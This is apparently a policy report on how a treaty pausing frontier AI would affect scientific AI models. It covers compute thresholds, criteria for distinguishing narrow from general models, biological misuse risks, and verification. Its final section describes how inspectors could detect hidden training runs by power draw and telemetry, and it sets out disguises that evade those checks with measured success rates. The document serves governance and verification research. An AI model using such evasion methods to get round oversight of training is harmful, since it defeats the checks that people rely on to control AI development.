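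| EDEN (28 billion) | DNA | 1.95 × 10^24 | Developers' total | Banned without an exemption |
| ESM3 (98 billion) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Published total | Banned without an exemption |
| xTrimo (100 billion) | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | Weights and tokens | Needs approval |
| ESMC (6 billion) | Proteins | 2.4 × 10^23 | Published total | Needs approval |
| Evo 2 (7 billion) | DNA | 9.4 × 10^22 | Weights and tokens | Needs approval |
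| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular structures | about 5 × 10^22 | Chips and days | Needs approval |
| Evo 1 (7 billion) | DNA | 1.3 × 10^22 | Weights and tokens | Needs approval |
| Aurora | Weather | about 6 × 10^21 | Chips and days | Free, but close to the line |
| AIFS | Weather | about 5 × 10^21 | Chips and days | Free, but close to the line |
| GenCast | Weather | about 3 × 10^21 | Chips and days | Free |
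| UMA | Materials | perhaps 10^21 | Weights and atoms | Free |
| MatterGen | Materials | below 10^21 | Weights and atoms | Free |
| FuXi | Weather | about 10^20 | Chips and days | Free |

### Is scientific AI growing into the limits?

For biology, at least, Epoch AI has measured how fast training compute is growing. It tracked the four largest models at each point in time in two groups, protein language models such as ESM and specialized protein models such as AlphaFold. Training compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year for the language models since 2021 and about 2.2-fold a year for the specialized models since 2022. The largest specialized models use roughly a tenth as much compute as the largest language models. Both groups had grown faster before, and *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) also describes this slowdown.

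These rates rest on 18 models of one kind and 17 of the other. For specialized models, the plausible range is 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold a year. Training compute for models like AlphaFold 3 would take about 30 years to grow from 5 × 10^22 FLOP to the ban's threshold at the low end, and about 18 months at the high end. The trend for language models hasn't held recently, at least among models with published figures. If the record had kept growing 3.7-fold a year after Evo 2 appeared in February 2025, the largest biology run would have reached around 8 × 10^24 FLOP a year later. EDEN, published in early 2026, used slightly less computing than Evo 2.

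A likely reason is a shortage of good data. Epoch AI's researchers think that the supply and quality of data limit biological AI more than computing does. Companies seem to agree. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs attributes the large gains of its new drug design system to private data and unpublished methods, and that the developer Boltz has agreed to train models on Pfizer's data. A compute cap would not interfere with collecting better data and might even push more money toward it.

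Still, larger models perform better. In *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models*, the EDEN team compared how well models of different sizes complete genes. The smaller ones often failed to reproduce the right arrangement of a protein's parts, while those with 7 billion weights did much better. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* reports that ESMC captures more of a protein's long-range structure as the model grows.

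The EDEN team also measured how much extra compute helps. They trained models of three sizes on two datasets and tracked perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next letter. Perplexity fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.058 on the company's own data and 0.047 on the public data used for Evo 2, so ten times the compute cuts perplexity by about 12% and 10% respectively. These gains are modest, and someone else should repeat the comparison between datasets, because the company has an interest in showing that its own data are better. Aurora's developers found something similar for weather, where a model ten times as large had an error about 6% lower.

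A small drop in perplexity can still matter if it gives the model a new ability, as happened with the arrangement of protein parts. But it is hard to say what biology would lose if nobody could train beyond 10^24 FLOP. The 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 used less than a twentieth of the larger version's compute and performs almost as well on several tests, though the larger version is more sensitive to deletions in some kinds of RNA. Researchers have also compressed Evo 2 to study how DNA folds. Arc Institute says the compressed version cuts time and memory 500-fold and still beats other current methods at predicting which parts of the genome touch. This compression depended on a large model that had already been trained, so a ban on large models would eventually hold back the small ones made from them.

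A team would need signatures for the scaling experiments that test whether a larger model is worth the money, as well as for the final run. Each of the EDEN team's comparison runs with 7 billion weights, for example, processed 350 billion letters, which takes about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

### Computing that is not training

Limits on training FLOP do not apply to running a trained model or a physics simulation, but the draft's hardware rule does affect them, because it covers any cluster above 16 H100s, whatever the chips are used for.

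Running a large biology model can take half of that allowance for a single query. *Near-Lossless Model Compression Enables Longer Context Inference in DNA Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 needs at least eight H100s to process a sequence of a million letters, and puts the price of such a server at $250,000 to $350,000. Designing DNA takes even more computing. Brixi and colleagues had Evo 2 write DNA in short pieces, used other models to score many versions of each piece, and continued from the best. The designs improved steadily as the team generated more versions.

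Some projects are large because they repeat a small calculation many times. Biohub's ESM Atlas contains 1.1 billion predicted protein structures. If each prediction took one second on one H100, sixteen H100s would need more than two years to produce them all. Virtual drug screening works the same way, with software testing millions or billions of molecules against a protein. No molecule's result depends on another's, so a company could spread the work over many small clusters in different cities, but the draft counts chips together if they work jointly on one task.

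Weather forecasters would have an easier time under the treaty. To estimate the chance of a storm, a weather service runs the same model many times from slightly different starting points, producing a set of forecasts called an ensemble. GenCast takes about eight minutes to make a 15-day forecast on one TPU, so 16 TPUs could make 50 forecasts in about half an hour. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, takes less than a minute per forecast. A basic ensemble would fit on unmonitored hardware, though a service that wanted thousands of forecasts several times a day might need a declared facility.

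Training a weather model would often take more hardware than the draft allows outside declared facilities, even where the run itself needs no approval. AIFS was trained on 64 A100s, which together are about as fast as 20 H100s. Aurora's 32 A100s are only as fast as ten H100s, but if they were the 80-gigabyte version, they had twice the memory the draft allows.

The largest computations in materials science generate training data. Interatomic potentials are trained on quantum-chemistry simulations, which calculate the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on each one. For OMol25, one of the datasets behind UMA, Meta and its partners ran more than 100 million such simulations, using about 6 billion processor-core hours. If each core performed between 10 and 50 billion operations a second, the total was between 2 × 10^23 and 10^24 operations. Generating the data may therefore have taken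 hundreds of times as much arithmetic as training the model. Those simulations ran on ordinary processors, so the hardware rule would not affect them if it covered only AI chips. But chemists are moving more of this work to AI chips because they are faster, and inspectors would then have to confirm that a cluster running for months was simulating molecules.

### Who would need permission

The training limits would barely affect materials science today. MatterGen and UMA could have been trained without approval, and their successors could be several times larger and still not need it. Weather forecasting would also be largely unaffected, but its models are close enough to the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP that modestly larger ones would need approval. Raising the threshold to 10^23 FLOP would give weather models more room and exempt AlphaFold 3 and the smaller Evo 2, but it would also exempt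 general models trained with similar amounts of compute.

Large protein models such as ESMC and xTrimo would depend on approval, and Evo 2, EDEN and ESM3 would have needed exemptions. Raising the ban's threshold would not separate these last three from general AI. DeepSeek-V3 took 3.28 × 10^24 FLOP by Brixi and colleagues' estimate, less than 1.5 times as much as Evo 2. A threshold between the two would ban a slightly larger DNA model and allow a slightly more efficient chatbot. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would allow every biology model in the table, but also a general model trained with three times as much computing as DeepSeek-V3.

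The better course is to keep the ban's threshold where it is and exempt the few science models that exceed it. Only three such cases are known since 2024, so officials could examine each one closely. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars, so a developer that can afford one can also afford to apply for an exemption.

Officials would have to assess a model's risks as well as whether it is really about biology, since a DNA model might help someone design a dangerous virus. Epoch AI found documented risk assessments for only 2.5% of the models on its list, many of them general chatbots. One exception is Evo 2, whose team removed viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data and confirmed that the model performed poorly on human viruses. The team also warned that further training could undo the protection. An exemption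 for a model like Evo 2 would therefore need conditions on who may have the weights and what they may train the model to do.

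## Can scientific AI be told apart from work toward AGI?

Inspectors could easily tell a weather model from a chatbot. The weather model is trained on atmospheric records, produces maps of future temperature and wind, and cannot write code. A genome model such as Evo 2 is almost as easy to classify. General models that do science are harder to classify, whether a developer has trained them further on biological data or only given them tools and a research question. A treaty that exempted scientific AI would have to specify whether the exemption covered these general models.

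### What they share

The transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, works on a sequence of tokens. Each layer mixes information between the tokens, giving more weight to those that matter most for the prediction. The tokens don't have to be words. DNA is already a sequence, but a measurement of a single cell gives the activity of thousands of genes in no particular order. *A survey on large language models in biology and chemistry* explains that biologists therefore rank the genes by activity and treat the list as a sentence. The transformer is now central to large cell models, according to *Artificial Intelligence Revolution in Transcriptomics*. Their developers also pre-train the models and then fine-tune them, as language-model developers do.

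AlphaFold 3, GenCast and MatterGen use diffusion, as do many image generators. In training, software adds random noise to real examples, and the network learns to remove it. The trained network can then start from noise and remove it in steps to produce a new protein structure, weather forecast or crystal.

Methods for choosing a model's size also carry over from language models to biology. The team behind scFoundation, a cell model, trained versions with 3, 10 and 100 million weights and found that the larger ones predicted hidden gene activity more accurately. In *Current opinions on large cellular models*, one of the developers suggests choosing a cell model's size by looking at language models trained on a similar amount of data. Research on language models therefore helps biologists directly, and a treaty that restricted its publication would deprive them of some of that help.

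The same companies often do both kinds of work. Google DeepMind builds AlphaFold and GenCast as well as the Gemini models. In mathematics, the same project can serve both purposes. Two OpenAI researchers who worked on a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, told Scientific American that they wanted methods that would work beyond mathematics. One of them, Hsu, added that everything in the project also had to be useful for building AGI. A treaty exemption for mathematics would have covered that project.

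Protein and weather models lack the training that makes a chatbot general. Their developers don't train them on a large share of the world's text or reward them for finishing long tasks with a web browser or a code editor. Aguirre (2025) explains in *Keep the Future Human* that training on text produces many abilities because a network has to acquire many of the skills people used to write all kinds of documents in order to predict the next word in them. Narrow models can also surprise their makers, but only within their own task, as when a chess program finds a move that no human would predict.

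### Four possible criteria

The simplest rule would be based on training data. It would exempt a model trained only on DNA, crystal or weather data, and cover one trained on a broad range of human writing. Inspectors could apply it before a training run began, since MIRI's draft treaty already gives them supervised access to the data. Most biology, weather and materials models would be easy to classify this way.

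The rule would miss some general systems, though. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and dozens of video games without being given their rules, used no human text, yet Aguirre lists it as strong in generality. A company that trained agents in simulated worlds might get a general system from data that looked like games. The rule could also cover the wrong products. Self-driving is nominally a narrow task, but Aguirre points out that a car needs extensive knowledge of the real world to be reliable enough for the road.

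A rule about outputs would exempt a model that can produce only one kind of thing, such as a weather forecast or a protein structure. It would suit GenCast, which can produce only weather forecasts. The rule would work poorly for models that write text, because text can be a list of genes, a diagnosis or a computer program. A company could also easily evade it by filtering a frontier model's output so that customers saw only the names of cell types, while the general model stayed intact. Inspectors would need to see what the network can produce without the surrounding software.

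Officials could instead measure what a model can do, regardless of how developers made it. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) offers a scale with two axes, performance and the range of tasks a system can handle. AlphaFold would rank very high on performance and very low on range, and a treaty could ban systems that rank too high on both. But the scale needs tests that nobody had built when the paper appeared, and the paper describes the requirements for them as challenging.

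Agreeing on the tests would be partly political. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) traces the lack of consensus about AGI to conflicting values, which better measurement cannot settle. American and Chinese negotiators would have to choose the tasks and passing scores while knowing which of their own companies' models would fail. Even a fully trained model may score low only because nobody has yet given it the right tools.

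Aguirre's own criterion combines three properties, whose initials spell AGI:

- **Autonomy:** the system can carry out tasks with many steps, or take actions with real consequences, without much human oversight. It also counts if someone could easily make it do so.
- **Generality:** it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- **Intelligence:** it matches human experts at what it does best. If it is a general system, it must match them across a broad range of tasks.

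Aguirre would regulate AI systems mainly by how many of three properties they are strong in: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy without generality, AlphaFold has intelligence without generality, and GPT-4 had generality alone. Developers could train a system strong in one property without permission. For a system strong in two, they would have to register the training, then convince the authorities before release that the risk of major harm was acceptably low. A system strong in all three would need approval before training and much firmer guarantees afterward. Aguirre would also ban any model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, or run at more than 10^20 operations a second, until countries agreed to raise the limits.

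This is the best of the four for deciding what deserves scrutiny, because it lets a model be superhuman at one job. It is weaker as a rule for inspectors. Aguirre concedes that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that can't easily be made autonomous. Much of the autonomy comes from software that lets a model call tools and check its own work, and a customer can add that software later. A model that only answers questions when inspected at the training site could be running experiments a month later.

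Negotiators could apply the criteria in sequence. Data and training methods should come first, because inspectors can examine both before a training run starts. Capability tests would then be necessary only for models that the data rule couldn't classify.

### Four cases

The table applies all four criteria to one system of each kind. Aguirre did not classify these four systems, so the entries in his column follow from his definitions and what he wrote about AlphaFold and GPT-4.

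| System | Training data | Outputs | General ability | Aguirre's properties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model (GenCast) | Past weather | Forecasts | None | Intelligence | Narrow |
| Genome model (Evo 2) | DNA | DNA and scores for DNA | None outside biology | Intelligence | Narrow, with biological risks |
| Cell model built on a language model (C2S-Scale) | General text, then cells and biological text | Text | Some, from the original model | Generality, perhaps intelligence | General, but no more so than the original |
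| General model as a research agent (Claude) | Text, code and practice at long tasks | Text, code and actions | High | Arguably all three | Frontier AI |

Evo 2 is narrow in the sense used here because researchers can adapt it only to tasks in biology, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* labels it general-purpose. It cannot follow instructions in English, and further training on genomes would not enable it to write code.

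C2S-Scale is harder to classify. Yale University and Google built it from Gemma 2, a language model with 27 billion weights that Google had already published. According to vandijklab's model card, *C2S Scale Gemma 2 27B*, they trained it further on more than 57 million human and mouse cells, each written out as a list of gene names. A user writes a question in English, pastes in the list for one cell, and gets an answer in text. *LLM4Cell* (2025), a survey of the field, lists chat among the model's functions, and *Single-cell multi-omics and machine learning for dissecting stemness in cancer* reports that it can also answer complex biological questions in plain English.

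It has also produced a new result. Many tumors escape the immune system because they display too few of the protein fragments, called antigens, that immune cells recognize. The team wanted a drug that would increase this display only where a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. They used the model to predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs, first in patient samples with that signal and then in isolated cells without it. Its predictions pointed to silmitasertib, which no published work had linked to this effect. In laboratory cells of a type absent from the training data, the drug alone had no effect on antigen display, but together with low-dose interferon it raised display by about 50%. Azizi and Perozzi (2025), in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, call this "an early first step", and much more work would be needed to show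 that the drug helps patients.

The second round of training doesn't look like work toward AGI, because it taught Gemma about cells and seems unlikely to have made the model better at planning or programming. It was also small, at a little over a billion tokens by the developers' account. That is about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP for one pass, far below the post-training ceiling in MIRI's draft. A treaty could permit projects like this if the finished model does no better than the original on tests of general ability. A developer might hide an improvement, but inspectors would have both models and could train each a little further to check for one.

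That rule would protect C2S-Scale but do much less for its successors. Azizi and Perozzi report that their smaller models could not separate the two settings in the drug search, and they attribute the larger model's success to its size. If they are right, the next improvement might require starting from a larger general model, which a pause would forbid. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) suggests another route, which is to combine the biological knowledge of ordinary language models with separate cell models and avoid the computationally intensive retraining. Aguirre expects developers working under a cap to use perhaps half their computing for general training and half for a specialty.

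Governments could not classify the research agent as scientific by its purpose, because the same model, with the same weights, can search DNA databases and work on the training code for its own successor. They could only restrict what people use it for. A pause on frontier AI would cover the agent's next version, however good that version would be at biology.

### General models already do science

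A treaty that paused general models would also give up whatever they contribute to science. The largest piece of evidence that they contribute much is very new. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased general model, covering 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer science.

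Mathematicians have barely begun to check OpenAI's proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Such a check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the result is new or important. Someone also has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the problem as mathematicians understand it.

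OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it has not released the prompts. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, said such claims should count as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The amount of human help matters for a treaty as well as for scientific credit. If experts steered the model toward good problems and promising methods, part of the achievement is theirs, and they might get similar results by steering an older model.

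Earlier work by OpenAI's Astra model supports the same conclusion about originality. The company said that Astra had solved ten problems, each open for at least a decade, for roughly $2,000 of computing, and supplied Lean proofs (The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*). Scientific American reported that the key step of one Astra result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. A co-author of the 2019 paper called it both creative and elementary. Drawing on earlier ideas makes the result less surprising but no less useful, since plenty of good human mathematics does the same.

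The biological evidence is weaker. In September, Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude model had found an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system is a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. It looks somewhat like CRISPR, the bacterial system used in gene editing. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. Anthropic says such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Nobody has shown what the system does or that it can edit genes, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

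Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years and had shared key unpublished findings with Claude. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence for Mestre's suspicion. Anthropic's account implies that its agents took less than a day to spot a pattern that specialists thought worth years of study, but if Mestre is right, his group's findings may have helped them.

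Controlled tests avoid this problem by using questions whose answers no model could have seen. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians contributed ten unpublished problems from their own research to a test called First Proof (Harvey, 2026, *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*). OpenAI attempted all ten. After hearing from experts, it judged at least five of its proofs likely to be correct and was no longer confident in a sixth, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Its researchers gave the model limited supervision, so the test did not measure what the model could do entirely on its own. Still, about half is a high score on new research problems, and the model is older than the one that produced the October manuscripts.

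In biology, the available tests mostly cover parts of a scientist's job. *CellVerse* (2025) tested 14 language models on single-cell tasks and found both real abilities and clear limits. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that Claude scored 0.83 on a test of understanding laboratory protocols, against 0.79 for humans (Buntz, 2025, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences*). Understanding a protocol is much easier than deciding which experiment is worth doing. Neither test covers the models of late 2026.

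### What science would keep, and what it would lose

Scientists could still do a lot with existing models if a pause left them in use. Meta says its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems, and that they used it through an ordinary chat window (ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026)). Novo Nordisk reportedly used Claude to cut the writing of clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. That figure comes from an announcement by Anthropic, Claude's developer, but even if the real saving is far smaller, it would continue during a pause. Aguirre quotes economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought models of the GPT-4 generation were already enough for 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth", provided developers kept refining models of that size. MIRI's ceiling on post-training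 would rule out some of that refinement.

The treaty's starting date would matter because OpenAI's mathematical model already exists but the public can't use it. MIRI's draft spares models already in use, so if the treaty began before the public got access, OpenAI might keep the strongest mathematical tool in the world while everyone else worked with older ones. To limit the harm to science, negotiators could require the owners of such models to give outside researchers supervised access.

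The loss from a pause would differ by field. Mathematics would probably be affected soonest, because a mathematician with a better model can have a better proof the same day. Developing a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, much of it spent on experiments and clinical trials, so a faster search for candidates removes only part of that time. The silmitasertib result still needs further laboratory and clinical work, and researchers still have to find out what Anthropic's enzymes do. Supporters of faster progress reasonably argue that more capable systems could also design better experiments and choose drugs less likely to fail in trials, but current evidence doesn't show how large that gain would be.

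Some of the acceleration also harms science itself. In remarks that Willison (2026) reproduced, the prominent mathematician Terence Tao warned in September that even a rumor of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising directions. Reviewing hundreds of machine-written papers also takes time away from other work, and a slower supply would let people absorb what they already have.

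The strongest published case against delay is that people could die waiting for a superintelligence that might have saved them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might extend their lives enormously. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist.

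In Bostrom's simplest model, an average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, unless it kills everyone at the start. If the chance of that is p, the expected remaining lifespan with superintelligence is (1 − p) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as p is below about 97%. In his fuller models, which account for progress in safety, people caring less about distant years and changes in quality of life, accepting high risks is still often the better choice.

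Those numbers concern whether to build superintelligence at all. A pause raises a different question, which is whether a year of waiting lowers the risk enough. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Suppose the chance of catastrophe today is 10%, so that 90% of people alive now would reach the long lives. After a year's delay, 99.25% would still be alive, and their chances would be at least as good overall if:

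0.9925 × (1 − p) ≥ 0.90

That requires p to fall to about 9.3%. On these simplified assumptions, waiting a year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by at least 0.7 percentage points. That reduction is easy to achieve if safety research is going well, but even a short pause would not be worthwhile if the time is mostly wasted.

Bostrom is less opposed to pausing than the surgery comparison suggests. Under many assumptions, the best course would be to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). The treaties discussed here would stop development earlier, before anyone had an AGI to study. Bostrom presumably prefers a later pause because safety work goes faster with the real system at hand. Amodei dismissed a pause in 2023 for a similar reason, but he now thinks extra time would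 help.

Critics object to the premise. One pointed out that under the simple model, a plan certain to kill 97% of humanity would be acceptable if it gave the survivors slightly more than 1,400 years each, a trade most people would find monstrous. The model also gives no weight to future generations, who would never exist after an extinction. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom acknowledges that he left out how to minimize that risk, and that it matters for an overall judgment. His older paper *Astronomical Waste* does consider future people and gives nearly the opposite advice. It calculates that each year of delay prevents an immense number of possible happy lives, but concludes that safety should still come before speed because extinction would prevent all of them.

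Aguirre replies that humanity can get almost everything it wants from narrow models and controllable tools in the hands of millions of human scientists. He admits that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost". He also argues that people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and that almost everyone would still benefit. That is plausible for the young, but Bostrom's argument is stronger for people who are already ill, because they may not live long enough to benefit.

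An exemption for narrow medical research changes this calculation, because every treatment the research produces lowers the number of people who die while waiting. The exemption also matters to people who care mainly about avoiding catastrophe, since a pause that visibly blocked cures would be hard to maintain. Narrow research cannot replace what a general research agent might do, and the exemption's supporters should say so.

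### Narrow does not mean safe

A model that is no use for building AGI can still help someone kill people. The clearest example is biological design tools, which predict how a change to a gene or protein will act or propose new genes and proteins. They work without general knowledge or goals of their own, since the user supplies the goal. A tool that can find a mutation that damages a human gene, or write the genome of a working virus that kills bacteria, could also help a skilled person make a pathogen more dangerous. That person would still need a laboratory, materials and considerable experience, so the model removes only one of several obstacles.

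Aguirre's counting rule would treat such a model leniently because it is strong in only one property. But he suggests in a footnote that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and takes no actions of its own.

The United States briefly had a separate reporting threshold for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found, but they did not need permission to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

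By size alone, the lower threshold would have covered Evo 2, EDEN, ESM3, xTrimo and ESMC, while the smaller version of Evo 2 would have fallen just short. The officials behind the executive order worried about pathogens and wanted to hear about biology models sooner than about chatbots, whereas there is reason to exempt those models from a treaty against superintelligence like MIRI's draft. Both approaches can be right, because the order was meant to guard against misuse by people and the treaty against a system that nobody can control.

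The amount of computing used to train a model is a poor guide to its biological danger. The further training that prepared Evo 2 to design bacterial viruses took a tiny fraction of 10^23 operations, and similar training on human viruses could take just as little. A hybrid like C2S-Scale might also have escaped the lower threshold, since most of its training was on ordinary text. A rule about hazardous data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect people, would track the risk more closely.

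The largest gap is that someone could connect systems that are each permitted on their own. Claude for Life Sciences already links a general model to laboratory notebooks, cell-analysis software and databases of published papers. A similar connection could let an existing agent plan a project, send designs to a genome model, read the scores and try again. A compute cap would not stop this, because it involves no new training. Aguirre recommends combining general and narrow systems, as long as people make the important decisions and there are firm limits on what each part can do. For biology, regulators would have to review both the models and the connections between them, and decide who may use general and biological models together.

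## Could inspectors tell permitted from forbidden work on the same chips?

Inspectors at a uranium plant can measure how far the operator has enriched the uranium. At a data center they would find rows of similar chips, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that no physical trace distinguishes permitted from prohibited computing. Experiments in 2026 partly overturned that view by showing that a chip's power draw reveals whether it is training a language model or only running one. Nobody has found a trace that distinguishes training a protein model from training a chatbot, so inspectors would need records, data and tests to tell those two apart.

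*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions. Did each declared job happen as described? Do the rules allow it? Did the declared chips also do undeclared work? Are there undeclared chips? Inspectors need to answer all four well, since a cheating government would exploit whichever one they were worst at answering. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that such a government might spend billions of dollars on deception, so a check that would catch a careless company may not be good enough.

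### Finding and counting the chips

The simplest check needs no new technology. Each government lists the data centers that hold AI chips, with the number and owners of the chips. Inspectors visit, check that a random sample of the listed chips is there, and install cameras so that nobody can remove chips unseen. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a registry could be ready in less than a year.

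Counting chips is useful because their number limits how much computing anyone can do with them. A hospital with 24 H100s, running at 40% of their rated speed with fast 8-bit numbers, could perform about 6 × 10^23 operations in a year. That is below MIRI's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP, whatever the hospital was training, and inspectors could establish this without seeing patient records. They would need other evidence to check compliance with the lower limits, since the same chips could pass the post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP in about two months.

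Undeclared chips are a much bigger problem. Millions of AI chips already exist, and no authority has kept track of them. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. To find the existing ones, governments would have to combine sales records, power consumption data, informants and intelligence work. Scher and Thiergart would rather trace chips than search for secret buildings, because AI chips look like other computer equipment from a distance and several modest sites can work together on one training run. They think a search for buildings may be effective if the sites that matter hold more than 50,000 chips. But a site one-fiftieth that size, with a thousand H100s, could be used to break MIRI's ban in about a month.

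Chips could also report where they are. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Several servers can narrow down the area without revealing the exact building.

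This method is vulnerable because anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could make a different machine answer in its place. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that its protection would withstand a determined government. In late 2024 they expected better-protected chips to take at least two more years. The alternative is to seal a separate secure processor into a tamper-proof case with an existing chip. They thought this might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

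### Training or inference?

Only training changes a model's weights. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that these changes can be detected in a chip's power draw. While the chip updates the weights, it spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw briefly dips. They clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Software trained on the recordings correctly sorted training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time, even for language models it had not been trained on.

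Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which mixes small updates into ordinary inference, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the model. Adding a test for the dip in power raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

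Chips record their own power, temperature and memory use, and these readings are easier to collect than those from an outside probe, which somebody has to attach to the chip and guard. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine of the chips' own readings, taken once a second, to look for training without access to code, weights or data. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method's accuracy averaged 98% but fell to 43% against the most effective disguise. A dishonest operator could also falsify these readings, since they pass through software that the operator controls. An outside probe avoids this problem.

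A single meter on the building's power supply would be far less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised training from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

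Only one of the eight evasion strategies tested worked. It hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, the strategy also required roughly two to three and a half times as much computing to reach the same result. These results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tried the software on a real data center. It also flags other work with a similar rhythm, which might include some scientific simulations.

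None of these methods separates permitted training from forbidden training. A hospital training a cancer model updates the model's weights just as a frontier company does. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only language models, so it is unclear how well their probe would recognize a weather or protein model. The methods would be most useful at a site that has declared only inference, such as a data center that serves an existing chatbot, because any training there would be a violation. Even there, reinforcement learning could be harder to detect, since the chips spend much of their time producing the model's attempts, which is inference.

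Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. Groups that train one model together have to share their proposed changes to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, that means sending 200 gigabytes, which takes 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link. A chatbot's answers are only text, so the same link could serve a great many users. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would probably suffice, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

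The link limit would work well against the largest runs. A group of 128 H100s at 40% of rated speed would need more than 60 years to perform 10^26 operations. But it would need only seven and a half months to perform 10^24, so the limit could not enforce MIRI's ban by itself. The limit would also obstruct permitted science such as Evo 2 and AlphaFold 3, which each took more than 128 chips to train. Projects like these would need a site with faster links and closer inspection.

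### Checking a declared job

For a small project, billing records may be the easiest evidence to get. Cloud companies know who rented their chips, how many and for how long. If AlphaFold 3's developers had rented their 256 A100s for 20 days, inspectors could have calculated from the invoice that the chips performed at most about 1.4 × 10^23 16-bit operations, well below the ban's threshold.

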